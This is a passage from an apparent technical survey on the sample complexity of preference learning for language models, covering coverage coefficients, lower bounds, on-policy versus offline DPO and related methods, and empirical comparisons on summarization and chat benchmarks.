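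Under two more conditions, the algorithm's loss becomes exactly zero, with high probability, after a finite number of trajectories. First, the best action must be unique in each state the best policy visits. Second, the features of the best actions in those states must span the features of the best actions in every state the data-collecting policy visits. The required number of trajectories includes the product of the coverage coefficients at all steps. If the coefficient is 2 at each of 20 steps, that product is about a million.

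Nguyen-Tang and colleagues also state that the data must cover everything some optimal policy does, or a constant loss remains. This is correct as a worst-case statement about linear processes, but the response with two examples is an exception, because it can be learned from its features even though it never appears in the data. Their algorithm considers only actions that the data-collecting policy sometimes takes, so it would choose the response with one example and lose 0.5 however much data it had.

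A small gap can also cause a different kind of harm in sequential decisions. In the four-candidate problem of Liu, Snyder and Wei, a tiny difference in optimal values can hide a large loss.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

The linear learner could judge the response with two examples only by assuming that a second example helps as much as the first. Suppose that a second example actually makes the answer cluttered, and that the reward for k examples is k − k²/2:

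| Number of examples | In the data? | Linear reward | Curved reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | No | 1 | 0 |

Both reward functions give every comparison in the data the same label probabilities, so the linear model will pass a test on held-out comparisons even if the curved reward is true. In that case, a learner that chooses two examples loses 0.5. If either reward could be true, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least 0.25 under one of them. The faster guarantee relies partly on realizability, which a fixed dataset can confirm only for the responses it contains.

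Adding k² as a feature would let the class contain both rewards. But the features of the three responses would then be (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the labels would determine only the sum of the two weights. Λ for two examples would rise from √8 to infinity. A richer feature set is more likely to represent the true reward, but it also leaves more possibilities that the data can't rule out.

A reward model with a small average error can still lead to a poor policy. Suppose there are a million prompts, each with a rare response that makes up 1% of the data for that prompt. On each prompt, the rare response is either better or worse than the common one by 0.2, with no pattern that the learner could use. A model that rates the two responses equally has a root-mean-square error of only 0.2 × √0.01 = 0.02 on data from the reference policy. But with 10,000 comparisons, the learner has no labels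 for about 99% of the prompts. It can only guess on those, and it loses about 0.1 on average against the best policy.

As in the argument for χPO's penalty, an average error of ζ can become an error of ζ√C on a response with coefficient C and cause a loss of the same order. More labels on the same prompts would eventually correct the error, but the number needed grows with the number of prompts. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) similarly spreads the uncertainty over many coordinates to prove a minimax lower bound for offline learning when the true reward lies outside the learner's class by a fixed average amount. The bound also applies to learners that return something outside the class, so it doesn't depend on restricting the learner to that class.

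The theory is less complete for neural networks whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues extend their estimation bound to nonlinear rewards, but the new bound includes a term that depends on the reward function's curvature and doesn't vanish as n grows. They leave open how to remove this term, which limits their guarantee but doesn't prove that accurate estimation is impossible. They also show that the true reward function still minimizes the training loss when there are infinitely many comparisons. But other functions may minimize it too, including some that agree with the true reward on every pair in the data and differ on responses that never appear there.

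## Can extra information or new feedback get round the limit?

More labels on the same pairs can't separate reward functions that agree on all of those pairs. But a learner may have other resources, such as more accurate labels, answers written by experts, or the chance to ask new questions. The two original hard problems, A-better and A-worse, show what such a resource must do to help. In both, a rare response A makes up 1/C of the data. A is better than a common response B by x in A-better and worse by x in A-worse. An extra resource improves the worst case only if it rules out one of these problems or provides records that tend to differ between them.

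Le Cam's method shows how much an extra record can help. If the record is independent of the labels and has a KL divergence of K between the two problems, the larger expected loss is still at least

(x/4) × e^(−nx²/C − K).

Nothing the learner computes from its existing labels adds to the exponent. A reward model trained on the dataset can label any number of new pairs, but those labels contain no information about A that the dataset lacked. The same applies when two-stage RLHF generates new responses and scores them with the fitted reward model.

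### Exact labels

If labellers always preferred the better response, the learner could fail only if the dataset contained no comparison between A and B. With C = 100, a pair contains both responses with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. The chance that none of n pairs contains both is 0.9802^n, which is about 13.5% for 100 pairs and 0.005% for 500. If π_ref never gives A, no pair contains both, however large n is, and the worst-case loss is still at least x/2.

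For one prompt, exact labels make the loss fall exponentially once n is well above C. With many prompts, the improvement is smaller. To see why, suppose the uncertain prompt is rare and comes up a fraction C/(2n) of the time. The dataset then contains about one useful pair on average, and none with probability 37%. With C = 100, n = 10,000 and x = 1/2, the loss is at least 0.005 × 0.37 × 0.25, or about 0.0005, compared with the bound of 0.009 for noisy labels. Exact labels change the order of the bound from √(C/n) to C/n, so it still depends on C.

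Exact labels also omit how much better one response is than another. Noisy labels reveal this under the Bradley–Terry model, because the size of the difference determines how often the better response wins. The best policy under a KL penalty depends on the sizes of these differences, so it would help a learner with that target to observe them directly. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses this case, in which a reward model gives the difference for each pair without noise. If the learner keeps sampling from its latest policy, the error falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the reward model's own error. This helps only if the reward model comes from other data.

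### Assuming that unseen responses are no better

Suppose we know that responses π_ref never gives are no better than the ones it does give. When A is absent from the data, this rules out the case where A is better, so a learner that always gives B loses nothing. But a pessimistic learner would have given B anyway, so the assumption only guarantees that B is no worse than A.

The assumption has no effect when A makes up 1% of the data. To rule out A-better in that case, we would have to assume that a rarer response is never better than a more common one. The best response to every prompt would then be the one π_ref gives most often, and we could find it without preference labels.

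A cap on the possible improvement is a more modest assumption. Suppose A never appears in the data, and we know it is at most 0.05 better than B but could be 0.5 worse. Always giving B loses at most 0.05. The best mixture of A and B lowers the worst-case loss only to 0.05/1.1, or about 0.045, so there is very little reason to try A. These results follow from the hard pair by the same arithmetic as before. They are only as reliable as the assumption, which we can't check from the labels when A is absent.

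### Demonstrations and verifiers

Demonstrations are answers that people write themselves. If an expert always writes the better response, one demonstration distinguishes A-better from A-worse, even if A never appears in the comparisons. Real demonstrators are less reliable. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes human preferences by a policy that gives each response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. A demonstrator who followed this policy and chose between A and B would pick the better one with probability σ(x), the same probability that it wins a comparison, so each demonstration would give as much information as one useful label.

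We can calculate how many records a learner needs to pick the better response 95% of the time when the gap is 0.1:

| Record | Chance that it favours the better response | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact label for A against B, or a perfect expert's demonstration | 100% | 1 |
| Demonstration by someone who is right nine times in ten | 90% | 3 |
| Noisy score of 0 or 1 for A | 60% | About 65 |
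| Ordinary label for A against B, or a demonstration that follows e^r | 52.5% | About 1,080 |

C doesn't affect these numbers because every record is about the choice between A and B. But with many unrelated prompts, each needs its own records.

A verifier is a program that checks a response, for example by running code or testing each step of a proof. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) treats both verifiers and human labellers as sources of feedback on responses that the learner submits. A verifier that never makes mistakes needs to check A only once. It can even rule out A-better without checking A if B earns 1 and no response can earn more. But if B fails, someone still has to produce A for the verifier to check.

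### A second source of responses

Labels on another model's responses help if that model gives A more often than π_ref does, but how much they help also depends on how we pair the responses. The earlier dataset of 10,000 comparisons with C = 100 has about 198 between A and B. If we add 1,000 pairs from a second model that gives A half the time, about 500 of them will compare A with B. If the second model always gives A, none of them will, because every new pair contains A twice. But if we pair each of that model's responses with one from π_ref instead, about 990 of the 1,000 new pairs will compare A with B.

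Pooled data can therefore contain plenty of A and B but little evidence about which is better. A coverage coefficient calculated from the pooled responses does not reflect this, because it measures coverage of individual responses, not pairs. The usual guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that both responses in a pair come independently from the same policy.

### Choosing which pairs to label

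Most of the 10,000 labels in the worked example are for pairs that contain B twice. If the learner could see the pairs before anyone labelled them, it could request labels only for the 198 useful ones and get the same information. If six people independently labelled each of those pairs, the learner would have 1,188 useful labels and would pick the better response more than 95% of the time. Getting that many useful labels from random pairs would take about 60,000 labels.

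Choosing prompts at random can be just as wasteful. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves this with an example in which a random prompt is informative with probability only 1/N. A learner that labels far fewer than N random prompts will probably miss the informative ones, and its greedy policy's loss can stay above a constant.

In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose which pairs of trajectories from an existing dataset to label. They train several reward and value models on the labels collected so far, then request a label for the two trajectories whose difference in value the models disagree about most. This concentrates the labels on comparisons that could change the best policy, instead of refining reward estimates everywhere. On simulated robot manipulation tasks, they report strong performance with as few as ten labels.

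In the two-response problem, choosing which pairs to label removes the factor of C from the number of labels needed, but the pool must still contain about C responses before we can expect it to include A.

### What repeated sampling can gain

The learner can also generate new responses as it trains. *Coverage Improvement* compares this with training on a fixed dataset, using the best policy under a KL penalty as the target.

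The lower bound for the fixed dataset uses an example with one prompt, one very common response and d rare ones. The base policy gives each rare response the same small probability δ, while the target policy gives all the responses about equally often. For each rare response, the learner has to find out whether the target's log-probability is above or below a shared value by a small amount τ.

As in the bound for many states, Fano's inequality implies that getting most of these right takes evidence of order d, and n comparisons provide at most order n × dδ × τ². The learner therefore can't detect τ below order 1/√(δn). The paper's C is the largest feature coverage coefficient of any policy within a distance R of the target, and in this construction it is of order 1/δ. The error is thus of order √(C/n) for each rare response and d√(C/n) in total. The KL divergence between the target and the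 learned policy is at least of order C/n, capped at 1/d². The theorem bounds errors in the policy, not losses in true reward, so it complements the earlier reward bound.

On-policy DPO replaces the fixed dataset with a series of rounds. In each round, the current model generates a batch of pairs, labellers compare them, and DPO fits the next model to the new batch. Let r_k be the distance between the model's parameters and the target's after k rounds, and let C(r) be the worst coverage coefficient at distance r. Leaving out factors for the features and the reward scale, the guarantee for one round is

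r_{k+1}² ≤ C(r_k)/n.

C(r) is never more than e^(2r), so even a moderate reduction in distance can greatly improve the next batch. Starting from a distance of 3, with 1,000 comparisons per round and C(r) = e^(2r), the formula gives:

| Comparisons so far | Distance, on-policy | Coefficient for the next batch | Distance if all comparisons come from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 403 | 3 |
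| 1,000 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 0.060 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.034 | 1.07 | 0.37 |

By the same formula, reaching 0.034 with data from the base policy alone takes about 358,000 comparisons. Each batch still has to contain on the order of C(R) comparisons, where R is the largest distance allowed at the start. With 40 comparisons per round, the first bound is 3.2, which is larger than the starting distance, so the formula doesn't guarantee any progress.

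For a final parameter error of ε, the offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. On-policy DPO needs the larger of

C × ln(R/ε) and R²/ε²,

up to logarithms. The paper's summary mentions only the first of these, which is the larger one when the base policy is poor and the target accuracy is moderate. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and constants set to 1, an error of 0.1 takes a million comparisons offline and about 39,000 on-policy. For an error of 0.01, the numbers are 100 million and 250,000, and the on-policy number comes from R²/ε². Both methods need 1/ε² in the end, but only the offline learner has to multiply it by C.

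This result assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the target is a softmax policy whose score is linear in known features, and that those features vary in every direction under the target. Coverage must worsen with distance in a fairly regular way, such as √C(r) being convex. The comparison above also assumes bounded rewards. If an AI annotator supplies the labels, the policy converges to the annotator's preferences instead of people's. Because the target includes a KL penalty, reaching it exactly can still leave a loss in true reward.

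### The cost of the first useful batch

On-policy sampling can improve coverage only after the labels have provided some information about the target. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows how long this can take in an example with two responses. Response A has reward 1 and response B has reward 1/2, but the reference policy produces A with probability only e^(−c/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty and c is at most 1/8.

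Suppose β = 0.01 and c = 1/8, so A has a probability of about 4 in a million under the reference policy. Online DPO starts from that policy and labels one pair per round. There is about a 37% chance that every pair in the first 134,000 rounds contains B twice. Such pairs fit all candidate policies equally well, so DPO may keep the reference policy, which loses at least 1/8 on the penalized objective. The same argument applies to offline DPO and to versions that collect larger batches.

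The proof relies on how DPO breaks this tie, so it doesn't apply to every learner. Xie and colleagues propose XPO, which adds a term to DPO's objective that favours policies under which the reference policy's responses are less likely. In the example, the only alternative to the reference policy is the optimal penalized policy, which almost always gives A. After one pair of Bs, the new term breaks the tie in favour of the optimal penalized policy. XPO then compares a response from this policy with one from the reference policy, so the next pair almost certainly contains A and B. The coverage coefficient is still enormous, but the learner no longer depends on the reference policy producing A by chance, though it does need a candidate policy that can produce A.

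XPO's guarantee replaces the coverage coefficient with coverability, the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. For two responses, coverability is at most 2, because splitting the data evenly between them gives every policy a C of at most 2. Xie, Foster and colleagues introduced coverability for multi-step problems in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They proved that, given Bellman completeness, an online learner can succeed when coverability is small, even if it doesn't know which distribution would cover every policy.

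Applying the same condition to the best policy alone would be useless, because the distribution that policy generates always covers it perfectly. Coverability can also be much larger than C. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, the best response has C = 2, but coverability over all policies is 1,000.

### Exploring the wrong comparisons

Deliberate exploration can also go wrong, because a label measures a difference between two responses. Li and Yan construct a problem with three responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The reference policy gives all three equally often, so its coverage is good. An existing algorithm, VPO, favours responses that might be much better than a fixed baseline, which in this example is mostly the good response. If the first pair contains only bad responses, VPO favours them because their rewards relative to the good one are still uncertain. But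 it samples both responses in the next pair from its new policy, so it compares the bad responses with each other.

With rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that VPO loses at least 1/2 on the penalized objective in every round from the second to about the 11,000th. A fixed dataset of comparisons sampled from the reference policy would do much better here. Out of 100 such comparisons, about 44 would compare the good response with a bad one, and the good response would win about 32 of those.

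Drawing one response in each pair from the reference policy, as XPO does, avoids this problem but can cause another. Suppose two good responses have rewards 10 and 8, and the reference policy almost always gives a poor response with reward 0. As in the example for χPO's bound, comparisons with the poor response hardly show which good one is better. Li and Yan prove that if the reference policy gives the good responses rarely enough, this method can have a loss of at least 0.01 for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range.

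Their own method compares a response from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, so the policy used for comparison improves along with the learner. For problems without prompts, the average loss over T rounds falls like T^(−1/(β+2)), which is close to 1/√T for small β. The other factors in the bound grow polynomially, not exponentially, but one of them is the square of the number of possible responses, so the bound is of little use when a response can be any text.

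### Designing the comparisons in advance

*Coverage Improvement* also proposes a method that removes C from the requirement in only two rounds. It uses a G-optimal design, a tool from experimental statistics that sets how often to sample each option to minimize the largest prediction variance over all options. The method first finds such a design over the responses to each prompt, then decides how often to use each prompt. For A and B, the design samples each response half the time, however rarely the base policy gives A.

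In each round, half the data come from this design and half from the current policy. The first round's design data make the fitted policy accurate enough to cover the target well. In the second round, the learner also samples from that policy and can use the new labels to reach the final accuracy. Each round takes on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, for errors below order 1/d. The method still assumes Bradley–Terry labels, bounded rewards and a linear softmax target, but the features no longer have to vary in every direction under the target.

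This passes the test because the design data distinguish the case where A is better from the case where A is worse. But calculating the design requires knowing the features of every possible response to every prompt, including A, which the base policy has not yet produced. For a language model, that list is far too long to write out.

### Paying for responses instead of labels

Foster and colleagues study a learner without such a list, which discovers a response and its features only when a model generates it. They count the labels and the generated responses separately. Their lower bound uses one prompt with many responses, one of which is hidden and has a high reward. Every algorithm in their framework must either request feedback at least |Y|/8 times, where |Y| is the number of possible responses, or generate at least on the order of

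min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C}

responses. This holds even if the learner can sample from any softmax policy it likes, because a policy rarely produces the hidden response unless its parameters already point almost exactly towards it. The learner can search the d-dimensional space for those parameters, which takes exponentially many attempts, or draw about C responses from the base policy. With β = 0.05, d = 8,000 and a million possible responses, it needs at least 125,000 feedback requests or on the order of min{22,000, C} generated responses.

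Neither this theorem nor the two-response example fully establishes that every learner, online or offline, needs roughly C samples, though *Coverage Improvement* cites both as evidence for that claim. The two-response example applies to variants of DPO, and XPO avoids it. The theorem by Foster and colleagues applies to all algorithms in their framework, but it bounds the number of generated responses. With only two possible responses, |Y|/8 is less than one request, so the bound is trivial.

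The SpannerSampling algorithm generates many pairs of responses from the base policy and requests feedback only when a pair's features differ in a direction that earlier feedback hasn't covered. The number of these requests depends on the number of features. The algorithm then fits a reward model and explores further by generating responses from the base policy and keeping more of those that the model rates highly. The total amount of feedback doesn't grow with C, but the number of generated responses grows in proportion to it.

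The two-response problem shows the difference. Suppose C = 10,000 and the gap is 0.1. A learner that labels random pairs needs about 5.4 million labels to pick the better response 95% of the time. A learner that first generates responses without labelling them needs about 10,000 responses to find A once, and can then use about 1,080 labels to compare it with B. If the base policy never generates A, sampling from it won't help, and A has to come from another source, such as a person who writes it.

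## How far do the bounds describe language-model training?

Small differences at each token multiply, so C can become enormous for long responses. Suppose one token in eleven from π_ref is a small slip, such as a clumsy word, and the comparator never slips but otherwise chooses tokens in the same proportions. Each token in its responses is then 1.1 times as likely under the comparator as under π_ref, so the density ratio for a 500-token response is 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10^20. Every response of that length from the comparator has this ratio, so the largest and average ratios are equal.

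Huang and colleagues trained their models on about 92,900 comparisons. With constants set to 1, that makes √(C/n) about 73 million, for a reward that can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 5 × 10^22 comparisons. The lower bound isn't informative here either. A dataset of ordinary size almost certainly contains no response without slips, so the two-response construction gives a loss of about 1/4 on one of its two problems, and the loss would be the same if C were a billion. The bounds explain why poor coverage can cause loss, since labels carry little information about responses the data barely contain, but they don't predict how much a particular training run will lose.

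### Structure and nearby comparators

Preference tuning often works with far fewer than 10^22 comparisons, so it must rely on structure in the rewards, comparators close to π_ref, or both. The example with slips shows how much either can help.

Suppose each slip lowers the reward by the same unknown amount. Responses in the data contain about 45 slips on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4, so the two responses in a pair usually differ by several slips, and the learner can estimate from the labels how much each slip lowers the reward. If the number of slips is the only feature and its average is the baseline, the feature coverage coefficient Λ is exactly 5, although C is 5 × 10^20. With 92,900 comparisons, Λ/√n is about 0.016. This result depends on the assumption that every slip lowers the reward equally. Hardly any response in the data has fewer than 20 slips, so the learner is extrapolating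 when it concludes that a response with none is even better.

A less ambitious comparator helps even without such an assumption. For example, it could draw 16 responses from π_ref and return the one with the highest true reward. This policy gives any response at most 16 times as often as π_ref does, so C is at most 16 however long the responses are, and √(C/92,900) is at most about 0.013. If there are no ties, its response is still better than a fresh one from π_ref 94% of the time, so competing with it would be a considerable achievement.

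That figure leaves out the factor for the size of the policy class. If we count every possible setting of a billion 16-bit parameters, the logarithm of the class size is about 11 billion, which raises the bound from 0.013 to about 1,400. The guarantees would therefore be far too loose to be useful even if coverage were excellent, and small C alone can't explain a good training result.

According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), offline preference optimization typically reweights behaviour that the model can already produce, and its main weakness is that supervision is limited to the comparisons in the dataset. This description fits the nearby comparator.

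### How far trained models move from the reference policy

We can't calculate C for the unknown best policy, but we can measure how far the learned policy has moved from π_ref, since both assign a probability to any response. Song and colleagues measured this in 2024 when comparing DPO with their hybrid method HyPO on TL;DR, a standard summarization dataset. They used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, limited summaries to 53 tokens, and had GPT-4 judge the results. The last column below follows from their KL divergences, because the average density ratio is always at least e^KL.

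| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref | Average density ratio is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 | 3 × 10^19 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 | 6 × 10^11 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 | 9 × 10^29 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 | 2 × 10^21 |

Even at the smallest of these divergences, a typical token is about 1.7 times as likely under the trained policy as under π_ref, so a factor of 1.1 per token is modest by comparison.

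Learning these policies may not have required 10^11 or more comparisons, because much of the density ratio may be unrelated to reward. If a policy always picks the same one of two equally good and equally common wordings, the ratio doubles with each such choice but the reward stays the same. Another policy might earn as much reward while staying much closer to π_ref.

HyPO's advantage over DPO also can't come from better coverage in the labelled data, because both methods used the same comparisons and HyPO's extra responses have no labels. HyPO had a similar advantage in a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of a strong reference model, the length-corrected win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On summarization, HyPO still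 did worse than published results for two-stage RLHF. Song and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may not explain all of this gap and suggest that a separately trained reward model may generalize better.

### A measure that ignores extreme ratios

An enormous C can come from a small share of a policy's responses. Suppose that, for one prompt, the comparator's density ratio is 5 × 10^20 on 1% of its responses and at most 100 on the others. Both versions of C are then enormous. But a policy that leaves out that 1% of responses has a coefficient of at most about 101, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected reward is at most 0.01 lower.

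Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that reflects this. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response from a target policy π has a density ratio of at least N relative to the model π̂:

Cov_N = P_π[π(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N].

In the example, Cov_101 is 1%. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N responses and a task-specific reward picks the best one. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a small Cov_N is provably both necessary and sufficient for this method to work well.

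They also measured the profile in models trained on a graph reasoning task. During training, the KL divergence from the data distribution fell steadily, while the profile sometimes got worse. For large N, the profile was a better predictor than the KL divergence of whether at least one of N attempts would succeed. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but the profile didn't. Long responses can therefore make the typical density ratio very large without making coverage bad in the sense that matters for sampling.

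This is good evidence that coverage matters for finding a correct answer, but it doesn't test the √(C/n) rate. Best-of-N sampling checks each response against the true reward, whereas an offline learner has only noisy labels on a fixed set of pairs. The measurement is also difficult to repeat on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues note that neither quantity can be estimated in general, because both depend on the unknown probabilities of the data distribution. Distillation is an exception, because the data come from a teacher model whose probabilities are available.

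### Same data, different algorithms

Huang and colleagues compared χPO, their pessimistic variant of DPO, with DPO itself on the TL;DR summarization task. Both methods started from a fine-tuned Pythia model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o compared their summaries with those in the fine-tuning dataset for 512 prompts, and the win rates below are averages over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
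|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Both methods use the same comparisons and reference policy, so each comparator has the same C under both. DPO's collapse to 0.5% is therefore a failure of the algorithm. No lower bound makes it unavoidable, and returning the starting model unchanged would almost certainly have done better.

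The result agrees with the theory's prediction that a KL penalty gives weak protection against overoptimization. However, the first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is well within the noise. DPO's best result is also in that row, so someone who tuned β and stopped early would have gained little from switching. The theory includes problems on which DPO fails for every β, but this experiment doesn't show that summarization is one of them.

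Huang and colleagues also found that χPO stayed much closer to π_ref than DPO did at the same β, so a given β doesn't restrain the two methods equally. Separating the effect of the penalty's form from that of its strength would require comparing the methods at equal distances from π_ref.

To stabilize training, Huang and colleagues also replaced the density ratio in χPO's loss with a power of it, clipped extreme values, and searched over four combinations of two extra settings that DPO doesn't have. In five of the six rows, the chosen power appears to have been the fourth root, which gives a weaker penalty than the χ² divergence in the main theorem. They mention that such penalties have similar guarantees, except that the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly as n grows. Optimization may therefore explain part of χPO's advantage, and the experiment supports a family of penalties stronger than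 KL more than it supports the χ² penalty in particular.

### Same algorithm, different data

Testing coverage itself means keeping the algorithm fixed and changing the data. On-policy training does this, because each round compares responses from the latest model.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* includes two such experiments. One, on TL;DR, compares five rounds of on-policy DPO with off-policy training that makes five passes through the first round's data. A Pythia reward model with 6.9 billion parameters labelled the pairs. Over five runs of each method, the on-policy model improved quickly in both reward score and win rate, while the off-policy model stopped improving early and then got worse.

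The chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with labels from another reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rates were:

| Training | DPO | Preference distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Off-policy, three passes | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| On-policy, one round | 39.8% | 37.9% |
| On-policy, two rounds | 43.2% | 41.4% |
| On-policy, three rounds | 45.4% | 44.0% |

Preference distillation replaces each random label with the probability the reward model assigns to it. On-policy sampling also helped with this method, so its benefit doesn't come only from averaging out random labels. But off-policy DPO did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common falsehoods, scoring 57.2% compared with 55.5% after three on-policy rounds.

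These results fit the prediction that coverage improves from round to round, but they don't isolate the effect of coverage. The on-policy learner received new labels in every round, while the off-policy learner reused old ones. Three times as many labels would reduce √(C/n) by about 40% even if C stayed the same. Repeated passes over the same pairs can also cause overfitting, which is a more natural explanation than missing information for why a model gets worse. A fairer control would give the off-policy learner as many new pairs, sampled from the starting model.

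The reward model is another source of uncertainty. It scored new responses in every on-policy round, so any errors in its scores would enter the labels. The summarization results are reassuring because win rates judged by a different model rose along with the reward scores. But agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence than agreement with human judges.

*CroCo* (2026) changes the source of the responses more directly. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained with DPO on its own responses. With responses from the smaller model aya-3B and everything else unchanged, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The paper attributes this difference to who generated the responses, not to their quality. aya-3B's improvement in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses gives this explanation some support. Still,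 the comparison changes coverage and quality together, and a small model's responses might be good enough to teach that model but too poor to teach a larger one.

In Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the starting model is always the same 8-billion-parameter model, and quality is what varies. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and built DPO datasets from different combinations. On more than 41,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses, they found:

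| Preferred response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second worst | 34.5% |
| Best | Middle | 34.2% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |

The untrained model's win rate was 12.7%. Including the best responses made a large difference, while changing the rejected response made little difference. One would expect this if a learner needs data that contain good responses.

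But good responses can also help as examples to imitate, without any comparison. When Pan and colleagues trained the same model only to imitate the best responses, it reached 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for a version of DPO that paired those responses with the model's own latest output. Most of the improvement in the table could therefore come from demonstrations. The two-response construction rules out learning from demonstrations, because A is equally common in both problems.

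Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that a DPO update doesn't change the probability of a response that can't appear in the data. DPO's loss doesn't directly push that probability up, but the theorem can't hold for language models in general. The probabilities of different responses depend on shared parameters and must sum to one, so an update on one pair usually affects other responses too. Song and colleagues prove that when rewards and policies are linear in shared features, DPO can raise the probability of a best response that never appears in the data while lowering or leaving unchanged the probability of every response that does. Such extrapolation is another reason why a large density ratio need not mean a large loss.

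*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), by contrast, compares 21 ways of constructing DPO datasets and concludes that choosing the right rejected response is critical. In its experiments, the best rejected responses had rewards about two standard deviations below the average for their prompt. The two papers select their pairs differently, so both findings may be right for the datasets they tested. Neither reports a coverage coefficient, but one wouldn't resolve the disagreement because it ignores how the responses are paired.

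### Why no experiment can confirm a bound for all algorithms

A cleaner experiment would start with a large pool of responses and make one useful kind progressively rarer, while keeping the number of pairs, the labeller and the training method the same. Plotting the loss against the coefficient would show how quickly that method deteriorates as coverage gets worse. The result would still describe only one method on one family of problems. Even if several methods failed, another might succeed on those problems, and the problem that is hard for it might not be among those tested.

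A single counterexample would refute the lower bound. In a simulation of A-better and A-worse, we know the true rewards and can calculate an algorithm's expected loss on both problems. If both losses were below the bound, the proof would have to contain an error. We can't do this check with a language model because nobody knows the true reward or the best policy. A win rate from an AI judge is a substitute for the true reward and provides no information about the best policy.

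We can still construct a language-model version of the case in which A never appears, using two reward models that agree on every pair in a dataset but favour different responses that the dataset lacks. If no policy does well under both, every algorithm that sees only the dataset must fail under at least one of them, and we can show this without training anything. We need experiments and human judgements to find out whether people's actual preferences leave both reward models plausible.
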